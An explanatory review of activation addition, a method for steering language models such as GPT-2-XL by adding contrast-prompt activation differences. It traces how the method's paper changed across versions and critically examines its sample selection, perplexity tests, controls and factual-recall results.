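# How the activation addition posts became papers: tests, reviews and changed claims, 2023–2024

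## The method and its successive texts

Activation addition (ActAdd) is a technique for changing what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the request. The user picks two short prompts that differ in the relevant way, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on both, and subtracts one set of internal numbers, called activations, from the other. The user then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processes a third text. Adding "Love" minus "Hate", for example, can turn a continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult into a declaration of affection.

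Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and several collaborators described the technique in May 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum widely read in AI safety. They rewrote the post as a paper, put five versions of it on the preprint server arXiv between August 2023 and October 2024, and revised the text once more for a conference. The procedure hardly changed, but the title, the models, the tests and some of the claims did, so two people who cite "the ActAdd paper" may mean rather different texts.

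### Inside a forward pass

The models are decoder-only transformers, the type behind most text generators. Such a model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. The first language model on which the group tried the method was GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its token vectors has 1,600 entries.

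The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2-XL. Each layer computes a correction to the vector at each position and adds it, so the vector is a running sum of what the token and all the layers so far have contributed. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each correction combines the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time.

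A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers computed during a forward pass are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they determine how each layer computes its corrections. Finetuning permanently changes the weights, whereas ActAdd changes activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the weights.

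### The algorithm

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) write the contrast pair as $p_+$ and $p_-$, the user's prompt as $p^*$, the injection layer as $l$ and the injection coefficient as $c$. The number $a$ sets the position in the user's prompt where the addition starts. The procedure has six steps.

1. Pad the shorter of the two contrast prompts on the right with filler tokens until both have the same number of tokens. Otherwise the subtraction in step 4 would run out of partners.
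2. Run the model on $p_+$ and record the residual stream at every position just before layer $l$. Call the record $h_+^l$.
3. Do the same with $p_-$ to get $h_-^l$.
4. Subtract, position by position: $h_A^l = h_+^l - h_-^l$.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt $p^*$ as far as layer $l$, which gives $h^l$.
6. Multiply $h_A^l$ by $c$, add the product to $h^l$ from position $a$ onwards, and let the forward pass continue through the remaining layers.

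At the positions that the contrast prompts cover, then,

$$h^l_{\text{steered}} = h^l + c\,(h^l_+ - h^l_-),$$

and at every other position the stream enters layer $l$ as it was. Steps 1 to 4 need doing only once. The result is the steering vector (strictly a short sequence of vectors, one per position), and the user can store it and apply it to any number of prompts.

Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" cancels what the two prompts share. The activations for "Love" also reflect that the text is very short, that this is its first word, and that the word has a capital letter, most of which is true of "Hate" as well. Among the failures that Turner and colleagues print is a vector made from "Love" and a blank space, which left GPT-2-XL insulting people much as before. Even with "Hate", the remainder may include more than the contrast between love and hate, because it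 contains every difference between the activations for these two prompts at this layer in this model.

The contrast prompts are usually shorter than the user's prompt, and the group always sets $a = 1$, which puts the addition at the front. The vector is therefore not added directly to most of the prompt or to the generated tokens. It affects them through attention, because every later position can attend to the altered ones in layer $l$ and in each layer above it. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who independently developed a related method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), add their vector at all positions instead. Turner and colleagues say that method also needs dozens of examples to find its vector, while ActAdd can use just two prompts.

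### A worked example

Invented numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. Take a model whose residual stream has two entries instead of 1,600, and let "Love" and "Hate" be one token each. The program puts a special marker in front of every text, so each contrast prompt has two positions. Suppose that the activations just before layer 6 are these:

| Position | "Love" | "Hate" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
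| start marker | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |
| word | (2, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 4) |

The zeros in the first row would appear in a real model too. The start marker has nothing before it to attend to, so its activations are the same in every text and subtracting them gives zero. The steering vector takes effect only at the next position.

The user's prompt, "I hate you because", consists of the marker and four words. Suppose the stream at "I" is (3, −2) when it reaches layer 6. With a coefficient of 1, the addition changes it to (3, −2) + (1, 4) = (4, 2), and with a coefficient of 5, to (3, −2) + (5, 20) = (8, 18). The streams at "hate", "you" and "because" enter layer 6 unchanged and begin to differ from their unsteered values inside that layer, when its attention reads the altered position.

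The effect of the larger coefficient is clearer from the vectors' directions than from their sizes, because a transformer layer rescales each vector to a standard length before using it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Coefficient | Stream at "I" | Cosine with the steering vector |
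|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (3, −2) | −0.34 |
| 1 | (4, 2) | 0.65 |
| 5 | (8, 18) | 0.99 |

With a coefficient of 1, the layer receives a blend of "I" and the love–hate difference. With a coefficient of 5, it receives almost nothing but the difference at that position. The coefficient can also be negative. At −1 the stream would be (2, −6), a push towards hate. Prompting has no counterpart to this, since a word is either in the prompt or not, and "Love" can't be given a weight of 5 or −1 at a single position.

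A user has to choose $c$ and $l$. Turner and colleagues searched a grid, usually with coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and say that the settings are stable enough in practice that users don't need a new search each time. This seems somewhat optimistic given how much the settings vary in their own GPT-2-XL examples. They add the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" before layer 6 with a coefficient of 15, and a vector for conspiracy theories before layer 23 with a coefficient of 1, below their usual range. They also write that the middle layers work best, as they expected from earlier research, but when they systematically varied the layer for a topic vector, it worked best at layer 6 of 48, near the start of the network.

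The words "Without Optimization", which were in the paper's title for its first four versions, mean that the method uses no gradient descent. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by starting with an arbitrary vector and adjusting it step by step until the model produced the desired text. Each step needs a backward pass, a second, more demanding computation that works out how every number should change. ActAdd needs only forward passes, so it runs on any machine that can run the model. But a person still tries out contrast pairs, layers and coefficients and keeps what works. The method also requires access to the activations, which commercial interfaces to language models generally do not give.

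### Perplexity and baselines

Much of the evidence for and against the method comes in one unit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. If the model assigns the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each in view of the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the sentence's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had probability 1/4. If steering raises the third probability from 1/8 to 1/2 and leaves the others alone, the perplexity falls to about 2.8. The ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is about 0.71, and a ratio below 1 means that steering improved the prediction.

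The papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first tests whether the steered model predicts human-written text, such as web pages about weddings, better or worse than it did before steering. In the second, the steered model writes the text and a separate scoring model computes its perplexity. The papers call this figure disfluency and use it as a proxy for poor quality. The proxy is rough because original phrasing also raises perplexity, as garbled text does, while dull, repetitive text can have very low perplexity.

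Neither figure means much without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline is either the same model without steering, which isolates the effect of the steering vector, or a rival method for the same job. Comparison with a rival method is the harder test, and the one that matters for deciding whether to use ActAdd.

### From the maze post to the ICLR revision

In March 2023 Turner and others reported that they could redirect the behaviour of a small maze-solving network by adding vectors to its activations. For example, they could make it ignore the cheese it had been trained to find. The May post applied the same operation to a language model, GPT-2-XL. Gavin Leech, then at the University of Bristol, joined to turn the post into a paper. The statement of contributions credits him with new experiments, the formal version of the algorithm and a main text based on the earlier post. He says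 on his website that he spent 190 hours on the work.

| Date | Text | Models | Authors added | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Maze post | Maze-solving network | Turner, Peli Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart, as the paper later cites it | Steering a trained agent with activation vectors |
| May 2023 | GPT-2-XL post | GPT-2-XL | David Udell, Ulisse Mini, Monte MacDiarmid | The method on a language model; sample completions and first perplexity tests |
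| 20 August 2023 | v1 | GPT-2-XL | Leech | Formal algorithm; larger tests on web text and factual recall |
| September 2023 | Forum announcement of the paper | GPT-2-XL | None | Short summary of v1's tests for the forum's readers |
| October 2023 | Maze paper | Maze-solving network | Mrinank Sharma, Austin Meek | The maze work as a paper of its own, with Mini as first author |
| By 13 November 2023 | v2, then v3 (13 November) | GPT-2-XL | None | Revisions before the toxicity and sentiment benchmarks |
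| June 2024 | v4 | OPT and LLaMA-3 besides GPT-2-XL | Juan J. Vazquez | Toxicity and sentiment benchmarks |
| 10 October 2024 | v5 | As in v4 | None | New title, "Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering" |
| After v5 | ICLR revision | Mainly LLaMA-3.1-8B; GPT-2-XL for the older tests | None | Repeated benchmarks against more rivals; no claim to the best published results |

Vazquez, of Arb Research, ran the toxicity and sentiment experiments on OPT and LLaMA, two families of language models from Meta. The group also repeated its GPT-2-XL experiments on two models of intermediate age, GPT-J-6B and the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA. The appendix of v5 includes these replications.

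The paper went through some form of review at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and may also have been submitted to AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. In v4 and v5, Turner and colleagues thank an anonymous ICML reviewer for "extremely thoughtful comments", but do not give the year, the track or the verdict. The evidence for AAAI is weaker. The first page of v1 has the AAAI 2024 copyright line, but that line comes with the conference's template, which anyone can use for a preprint, so it does not show that the paper was submitted. A submission is plausible because the group had said on the forum that it was aiming for a conference paper.

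The paper was submitted to ICLR 2025. Leech's website links to its entry on OpenReview, the platform where ICLR publishes submissions and reviews, and reproduces the text from the source files of what it labels the ICLR 2025 version. The page, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), oddly combines parts of two versions. The old title, the year 2023, six authors and the old abstract appear at the top, followed by the later paper with its new title, a seventh author and an abstract that says ActAdd does not reach the state of the art. The page labels the whole a "preprint".

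The algorithm's six steps are the same in v5 and the ICLR revision, as are the settings of the two main GPT-2-XL tests, on wedding-related web text and factual recall. Nearly all the other evaluation methods changed. Turner and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in v5 to judge whether completions were on topic, with 100 completions per topic, and GPT-4o-mini in the revision, with 1,000. They also replaced the sentiment classifier for film reviews, added a second toxicity dataset, and computed disfluency with LLaMA-3.1-8B instead of OpenAI's davinci-002.

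The rule for sampling the next token also changed. In v5 the model could draw only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 30 percent of the probability; in the revision it could draw from all tokens. Sampling from fewer tokens makes text more predictable, which lowers its perplexity. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, an unsteered LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters has a disfluency of 6.3 in v5 and 16.0 in the revision. The scoring model changed too, and the revision calls the steered model LLaMA-3 in some places and LLaMA-3.1 in others, so the two texts are not enough to tell how much each change contributed. Figures can therefore be compared only with others from the same version.

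The last arXiv version, v5, dates from October 2024 and includes a claim to state-of-the-art results that the authors dropped in the ICLR revision.

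## Sample completions and the controls on them

The main evidence in the May 2023 post was a series of sample texts. For each steering vector, the group printed GPT-2-XL's completions of a prompt with and without steering. In *ActAdd*, the September forum announcement, the group presented the paper as a write-up of the same work with "a few systematic tests" added. The paper reused the samples almost unchanged.

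The paper, originally titled *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), begins with two sample completions. The first continues "I hate you because" with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The second uses a vector made from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". After the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the speaker apologises for being unable to help in the unsteered completion, but discusses an episode of a programme called "Wedding Season" in the steered one. The appendix includes more examples, such as a completion in which a vector for conspiracy theories changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to a secret CIA prison.

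### How the group drew and chose the samples

Turner and colleagues fixed the sampling settings before the experiments began, including the 30 percent limit on likely tokens that v5 still used and a penalty for repetition. They later found the limit unusual and asked Peli Grietzer, a co-author of the maze post, to find good settings for an unsteered GPT-2-XL without telling him theirs. He chose different ones, and all the effects reappeared when the group reran the samples with his settings, so their original settings don't explain the effects. The effects also reappeared with two other random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws.

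How the samples were selected is a bigger worry. According to the paper's appendix, the group generated three completions with steering and three without, and printed the pair it found most compelling. The main text instead attributes the samples to "one run of top-3 sampling", which normally means that the model picks each token from the three most likely. The group chose the love example as the best of 30 because it wanted a striking change without profanity, according to a footnote in the May post, which opens with the same pair of texts. The paper omits that footnote.

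If a steered text shows the intended effect with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ texts shows it is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

An effect that appears in half of all texts will show up in the best of three 87.5 percent of the time, and one that appears in a tenth of them will show up in the best of 30 about 96 percent of the time. The group also selected the vectors, trying various contrast pairs until some worked. It settled on 12 vectors that each showed something distinct, then dropped one because its first three completions were unimpressive. A success rate of about 56 percent per text would be enough for 11 of 12 vectors to produce at least one good completion in three. Five of the 11 are in the paper's table, and the other six are in an online notebook.

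For three vectors, the post prints all three pairs, which gives some idea of what the selection left out. All three texts steered with the wedding sentences mention weddings, and none of the unsteered ones do. All three texts steered with "Anger" minus "Calm" open with an insult, although one quickly turns into a news report about surgery. Results are more mixed for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", where one steered text directs the tower's visitors to the Vatican, one to Florence and one to the French Quarter of New Orleans. The paper prints the Vatican text and compares the effect to ROME, a method that edits a single fact in a model's weights. Judging by all three texts, it would be more accurate to say the vector moved the tower out of Paris but not reliably to Rome.

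The samples show that the effect exists. Nothing in the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" suggests weddings, so it is unlikely to be luck that all three of GPT-2-XL's steered completions mention them. But the samples can't show how often steering works, because the group chose both the vectors and most of the printed texts for their success. They also give little evidence of how much steering harms the model, which could write one good paragraph about weddings and still have become worse at everything else. And because the only comparison is with the unsteered model, they don't show whether a sentence in the prompt or a finetuned model would have worked better.

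### The vectors that failed

Turner and colleagues also print a table of three vectors that did not work on GPT-2-XL:

| Contrast pair | Layer | Coefficient | Steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 100 | Mentions weddings, but in broken English |
| "Love" minus a blank space | 10 | 3 | Insults, as without steering |
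| An instruction to follow the word "goose" with a scream, minus "I can say goose" | 10 | 7 | Gibberish |

The same wedding pair works in the paper's opening example, where the coefficient was 4. The size of the coefficient alone doesn't seem to explain the failure at 100, because the post also has a sample in which "Anger" minus "Calm" leaves the text readable at 2,000. The group could not explain the difference. Each layer rescales its input, and at either coefficient the vector makes up nearly all of the stream at the altered positions, so going from 100 to 2,000 changes little. The number of altered positions may matter more. The wedding sentences are almost as long as the prompt and so overwrite most of it, whereas "Anger" and "Calm" take up two tokens each at the start of a much longer prompt.

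The goose vector was an attempt to convey a rule that the model should do one thing whenever another happens. In the successful samples, the vectors introduce a subject or a mood, which is much less than an instruction.

The "Love" failure supports the group's advice to always subtract a second prompt, but that advice may not hold in every case. A reader of the post did a blind comparison of completions from "Love" alone and from "Love" minus "Hate", both at a coefficient of 5. He judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and saw no difference in coherence.

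The post has other failures that the paper's table omits. An hour's search produced no vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French. Another reader then built one for the smaller GPT-2 by adding up dozens of differences based on sentences that switch from English to French partway through. The output looked like French but made little sense, and the same was true of the small model's unsteered French. So a failed search may only mean that nobody has found the right prompts, or that the model lacks the skill. Neither the table of failures nor the table of successes is a reliable guide to the success rate, because the group kept no full count of the pairs and settings it tried.

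### Is it just an extra word?

The successful samples leave open whether the method is new. Adding a "wedding" vector to "I love you because" might have the same effect as changing the prompt to "wedding love you because", in which case ActAdd would just be an indirect way of adding a word to the prompt.

Turner and colleagues point out that a word in a prompt, unlike a steering vector, can't be given a weight. Prompting and steering are therefore different operations, but the difference might not affect the output, so they also ran an experiment.

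The experiment relies on the residual stream being a running sum, which starts from the vector that the model looks up for the token, called its embedding. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, recorded just before layer 20, is therefore

$$h_A^{20} = \big(e_{\text{Anger}} - e_{\text{Calm}}\big) + \sum_{k=0}^{19} \Delta_k,$$

where $e$ stands for the embeddings and $\Delta_k$ for the difference between the corrections that layer $k$ makes to the two prompts. If the vector only injects a word, the first term should be enough. The group recorded that term alone and added it before layer 20, with the usual coefficient of 10.

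When prompted with "I think you're", the model steered with the full vector wrote a string of obscenities. With the embeddings alone, it wrote "a little bit of a liar" and went on to talk about having to pay for things. The group noticed no more anger in further embedding-only samples than in unsteered text, and concluded that the embeddings have at most a very small effect. That would mean most of the anger comes from what layers 0 to 19 compute.

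The group notes that the embedding difference may have been too weak to have an effect, because the stream is much smaller in the first layers than at layer 20. It therefore recorded the vector before layer 2, by which point the stream has grown considerably, and added it before layer 20. The texts became noticeably angrier, though they swung between insults and compliments. Enlarging this vector about 2.9 times, to match the size of the layer-20 vector, strengthened the effect, but it was still weaker than the original. This is decent evidence that layers 2 to 19 contribute something besides size. However, the main comparison needs a size-matched run for the embeddings themselves, and the group doesn't describe one.

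Even a perfect result would rule out only a crude form of the hypothesis. A word in the prompt passes through layers 0 to 19, so by layer 20 it also carries whatever those layers have added. The experiment shows that a raw embedding inserted at layer 20 is a poor substitute for the full vector, but not whether the full vector acts like a word that has been in the prompt from the start. To test that, the group put "weddings" in front of a text and compared the model's predictions with those under steering, using perplexity rather than sampled completions.

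Some of the samples slightly support the sceptic's view. Two of the three texts steered with the wedding sentences contain the phrase "talk about weddings", which comes from the contrast prompts. The group called this mysterious because it had expected little information about individual words to remain at layer 20. The vector seems to carry some of its prompts' wording as well as their subject.

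### Random vectors and other controls

Alternatively, any large enough disturbance might make the model write something strange, and people might then see what they expect in it. The disturbance in these samples is large. At a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as long as the stream it is added to, so at the samples' coefficient of 10, it makes up roughly 90 percent of the stream at the altered positions.

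Turner and colleagues replaced the vector with random numbers, scaled to the same length at each position. At the length for a coefficient of 1, the texts hardly changed. At ten times that length, the output changed noticeably (in one sample, Shrek became female) but remained about as coherent as before. The longer random vector is the relevant comparison because the anger vector also needs a coefficient of 10. The group reports no general turn towards anger at either length, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size. Random noise barely pushes the stream towards anger or any other particular direction, because two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025.

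The group also compared next-token probabilities on dozens of prompts and found that the anger vector changed them less than a random vector did. They took this as a sign that steering is more targeted than noise.

The group also concluded that GPT-2-XL tolerates noise well, but that conclusion depends on where the noise is added. In these tests it affected the first few positions, and the model could still use the rest of the prompt. When the group instead added a wedding vector at the end of the prompt, wedding words became somewhat more frequent, but the text was often ungrammatical where the prompt met the continuation.

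Size also doesn't explain why some vectors work and others don't. In the post, "Anger" minus "Calm" makes the model angry, but the same words in lower case, each preceded by a space, have little effect at the same coefficient. The group measured the second vector and found it was not unusually short. Changes in capitalization and spacing that wouldn't matter to a human reader can therefore determine whether a contrast pair works, and users have to find this out by trial.

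In another test, the group added only the first part of a wedding vector, for example 800 of its 1,600 entries, and counted wedding words in 100 completions for each of six prompts. It expected this to fail because it thought half a vector would point in a very different direction from the whole. But if the entries are of similar size, the cosine between the half and the whole is √0.5, or about 0.71, so the directions are still close. Wedding words increased fairly smoothly as the group added more entries, except on the prompt about the friend, where 70 percent of the vector worked better than all of it. Turner and colleagues see this exception as a hint that particular entries encode weddings. A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the full vector was too strong at the chosen coefficient of 4.

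### Repetitions on GPT-J-6B and LLaMA-13B

The group tried two smaller versions of GPT-2 before GPT-2-XL, but those models wrote so badly that it was hard to tell whether the steering or the model was at fault. By v3, the paper's appendix also covered two larger models. On GPT-J-6B, Turner and colleagues repeated the probability tests with the wedding vector and again found an effect mainly on wedding-related words.

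The paper also includes samples from LLaMA-13B, which were rerun once, again taking the best of three. It reports "the same qualitative steering effect" but adds that three of the five vectors in the table failed to replicate. With the anger vector, the model called someone "a very lucky person". The vector meant to relocate the Eiffel Tower left it in Paris, and with the vector meant to stop the model from talking about people getting hurt, it still wrote about a rock hitting a child. The two successes were the praise vector and "Love" minus "Hate", though the second is weak evidence because the unsteered text also turned to love within a sentence or two.

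Two successes out of five, after a best-of-three selection, is a poor result, but it may reflect the settings more than the method. The group used the layers and coefficients it had chosen for GPT-2-XL. LLaMA-13B has 40 layers instead of 48, so layer 20 is at a different relative depth, and a coefficient of 10 may not be equally strong in both models. A new search for settings might have fixed some of the failures. The table is evidence against the idea that settings carry over from one model to another.

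## Perplexity, topic and factual-recall tests on GPT-2-XL

The group chose which sample completions to print. Likelihood tests avoid that selection by measuring the probability the model assigns to existing text. A wedding vector that works should make text about weddings more probable, and if it doesn't damage the model, all other text should stay about as probable as before.

### Early checks in the May post

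The May 2023 post already had several such tests. In the simplest, the group gave the model one unfinished sentence, "I'm excited because I'm going to a", and added a vector made from "weddings" minus a space before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. Steering made "wedding" and "br", the token that begins "bridal", each more than ten times as likely to come next. "Game", "movie" and "conference" became less likely, while the probabilities of "great" and "party" hardly changed.

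To see which tokens accounted for the change, the group used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_t P_{\text{steered}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{steered}}(t)}{P_{\text{unsteered}}(t)}.$$

"Wedding" contributed 0.781 to this sum, and the next token, "br", only 0.024. On this sentence, then, the vector mostly made one word likelier.

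For a broader test, the group asked GPT-4 to summarise recent trends in the wedding industry and, separately, in the shipping industry. It split both summaries into sentences and computed the perplexity of each sentence while adding the vector before each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers in turn. Testing single sentences is stricter because the vector alters only the first positions of a text. Most tokens in a long essay would be far from those positions, so averaging over a long essay would hide any damage. The group made the test more lenient by leaving out the position that the vector directly alters, where the model's predictions are often nonsensical. It did so because the model doesn't generate text from that position in normal use.

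The vector lowered the perplexity of the wedding sentences at every layer except the first. Before layer 9, it also clearly raised the perplexity of the shipping sentences, which the group took as a sign that it was slightly breaking the model. Between layers 10 and 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences and left it unchanged on the shipping sentences. This range includes layer 16, which the group used again in the larger tests. The curves for Wikipedia descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread had the same shape as the curve for the shipping sentences.

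The post also tests sentiment, using 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive Yelp reviews of a single buffet restaurant in Las Vegas. The group steered with "worst" minus a space. At nearly every layer, perplexity changed most favourably for the negative reviews and least favourably for the positive ones, as intended. But after layer 4, it fell for all three groups. The group counted this as evidence against hidden damage. It is also a reason for caution about perplexity as a measure, since there is no obvious reason why a vector for "worst" should make praise easier to predict. Perhaps the vector captures something about customer reviews in general as well as negative judgement. Turner and colleagues list no Yelp test among v5's experiments, and all the perplexity tests they do list are about weddings.

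### Steering against a one-word prompt

The group also used perplexity to test whether a steering vector just acts like an extra word in the input. They compared a model steered with the wedding vector at layer 16 with an unsteered model that had "weddings" in front of every sentence. The table gives the ratio of each model's perplexity to that of the unmodified model.

| Sentences | Steering | "weddings" in front |
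|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding a word to the prompt lowers perplexity on wedding text about as much as adding the vector does. On unrelated text, the extra word raises perplexity by 13 percent, while the vector leaves it almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues call this good evidence that ActAdd works at least partly through a mechanism other than prompting.

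This conclusion may be too strong, because the word enters the network at the first layer and the vector only at layer 16. When the group added the same vector before layer 9, the vector, like the word, raised the perplexity of the shipping sentences. The gap in the table may therefore reflect how early the topic enters, rather than whether it enters as a word or a vector. The group also concedes that nobody would prompt this way, since a user who wanted text about weddings would ask for it in a sentence.

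The list of experiments in v5 is probably wrong to name OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, as the material for this comparison. All four figures match those in the May post to the last digit, and that post took its sentences from GPT-4's summaries.

### The OpenWebText test

As the group itself pointed out, a drawback of GPT-4's summaries is that they don't much resemble GPT-2's training data, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Better predictions on GPT-2's own training text would be more surprising. For the larger test in the paper, the group used OpenWebText, a public re-creation of that training corpus.

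Turner and colleagues counted a document as wedding-related if it contained any of nine words: "wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". This criterion is loose enough to include a politician's biography that mentions a marriage. They drew 300,000 documents at random, half of them wedding-related, and split them into sentences. They then ran GPT-2-XL on the text with and without the wedding vector, again at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1.

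For each document $d$, they averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens under the steered and the unsteered model. They then sorted the documents into bins by the share of wedding words among their tokens, such as 0.5 to 1 percent or 1 to 1.5 percent, and kept only bins with more than 1,000 documents. If $\bar{\mathcal L}$ stands for a document's average log-probability, the mean change in a bin $b$ is

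$$X(b)=\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{d\in b}\Big(\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{steered}}(d)-\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{unsteered}}(d)\Big).$$

Perplexity is $\exp(-\bar{\mathcal L})$, so dividing the steered perplexity by the unsteered one gives

$$\text{perplexity ratio}(b)=\exp\big(-X(b)\big).$$

An invented bin of three documents shows the calculation:

| Document | Unsteered average | Steered average | Change | Perplexity, unsteered to steered |
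|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.20 | −3.16 | +0.04 | 24.5 to 23.6 |
| B | −2.90 | −2.91 | −0.01 | 18.2 to 18.4 |
| C | −3.50 | −3.47 | +0.03 | 33.1 to 32.1 |

The mean change is X = 0.02, and exp(−0.02) is about 0.98, so steering lowers perplexity by about 2 percent in this bin. Because the averaging comes before the exponential, the result is the geometric mean of the three documents' ratios. Each document counts equally, regardless of length.

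The appendix of v5, the last arXiv version, still prints the perplexity ratio as −exp(X), with the minus sign in front of the exponential instead of inside it. This is an error, since a ratio of two perplexities is always positive and the printed formula gives −1.02 for X = 0.02. The main text of the ICLR revision describes the test without a formula. The error probably affects only the notation, because the ratios in the prompting comparison are positive.

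The group found that the ratio falls as wedding words become more frequent, while predictions of unrelated text stay about as good as before. With more than 1,000 documents in every bin, chance is an unlikely explanation for the trend. But the trend doesn't show that the vector conveys a topic, because it would also appear if steering only made the nine wedding words more likely. Suppose steering multiplied the probability of those words by about 2.7, which adds 1 to their log-probability, and changed nothing else. In a document where they make up 1 percent of the tokens, X would be about 0.01 and the ratio 0.99. At 2 percent, the ratio would be 0.98.

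### Which tokens gain

Turner and colleagues also checked which tokens the vector affects, using 500 of the documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, 29,000 of them distinct. For each token that occurs more than 20 times, they averaged the change in log-probability across its occurrences. The average changes roughly follow a normal distribution for most tokens, but the tails are heavy, and the positive tail is much heavier than the negative one.

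These are some of the tokens at the two ends. The last column is the exponential of the average change, which is the factor by which steering typically multiplies the token's probability.

| Token | Average change in log-probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.62 | 5.1 |
| br | +1.14 | 3.1 |
| wedding | +1.03 | 2.8 |
| OG | +0.87 | 2.4 |
| married | +0.86 | 2.4 |
| 08 | +0.71 | 2.0 |
| dating | +0.60 | 1.8 |
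| dress | +0.60 | 1.8 |
| Russian | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| Apple | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Image | −0.37 | 0.69 |

The paper describes the change for "bride" as an increase of 500 percent, but a fivefold probability is an increase of about 400 percent.

"Dating" and "dress" are not among the nine words that defined a wedding-related document, so the vector seems to favour a topic as well as particular words. The May post has similar evidence from GPT-4's summary, where "couples" and "celebrations" also gained probability. The absolute probabilities remain small, however. Where "wedding" occurs in the text, steering typically raises its probability from about 1 percent to about 2.8 percent.

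"OG" and "08" have no obvious connection with weddings. Turner and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts partly share directions. The tokens' rarity may be a simpler explanation. The unsteered model typically gives each a probability below 1 in 40,000, so a tiny absolute change can double it, and a token that occurs only slightly more than 20 times may come from very few documents.

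### The layer sweep

A model can give wedding words a higher probability without writing about weddings. For the layer sweep, Turner and colleagues returned to generated text, but used a count instead of chosen samples. For each injection layer, they generated 200 completions of 40 tokens from the opening "I went up to my friend and said", again with a coefficient of 1, and looked for wedding-related words.

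About 2 percent of unsteered completions contained a wedding word. Steering had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 percent of completions contained a wedding word. The effect declined in later layers. With 200 completions and a true rate of 90 percent, the standard error is only about 2 percentage points, so this is far better evidence that steering works than three chosen samples.

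The prompt is favourable because the group originally picked it to give GPT-2-XL a chance to mention weddings. The rate may also depend on small details of the setup. In a test for the May post, the group used the same prompt, layer and coefficient, but made the vector from "wedding" instead of "weddings". The 100 completions contained 0.70 wedding words on average, so at most 70 percent of them contained any. The plural, or a different completion length, may explain the gap.

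A more important problem is that this success rate of over 90 percent comes from layer 6, while the perplexity evidence that steering does little harm comes from layer 16, where the vector is less effective. The vector changes the topic most at layer 6, but that layer is also in the range where it made unrelated sentences harder to predict. A user has to pick one layer and can't count on getting both results.

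### Factual recall

To test for side effects on knowledge, Turner and colleagues used 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts that is part of the LAMA benchmark. The model receives the beginning of a sentence and must predict the next word. For example, the expected answer after "A salad spinner is used to remove" is "water".

The score is P@K, the share of sentences for which the expected answer is among the model's K most probable tokens. If $r_i$ is the rank of the expected answer to sentence $i$, then

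$$P@K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i\le K],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the answers to three sentences rank 1st, 4th and 30th, P@1 is 1/3, P@10 is 2/3 and P@100 is 1. Using several values of K makes the test more sensitive, because an answer that slips from 4th to 12th place changes P@10 even though the model's first choice was wrong all along.

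The curves with and without the wedding vector are nearly the same. This is reasonable evidence that a mild wedding vector doesn't disrupt the recall of facts such as those about salad spinners. Recall of some facts could still have worsened, since gains on some sentences could cancel losses on others. The test is also hard for GPT-2-XL even without steering. The benchmark's designers meant it partly for models that can read the words on both sides of a gap, and some of the openings give a left-to-right model very little information about the answer. Steering can't worsen recall of answers that the model couldn't produce without it.

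Other vectors can change factual answers, as the samples about Obama's birthplace and the Eiffel Tower show. In the ICLR revision, Turner and colleagues specify that the negligible effect applies to questions whose subject is unrelated to the steering vector. The revised abstract also describes ActAdd as "sometimes preserving performance on off-target tasks", where v5 had no "sometimes". In both versions, they acknowledge that they didn't examine effects on reasoning.

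### The cost in running time

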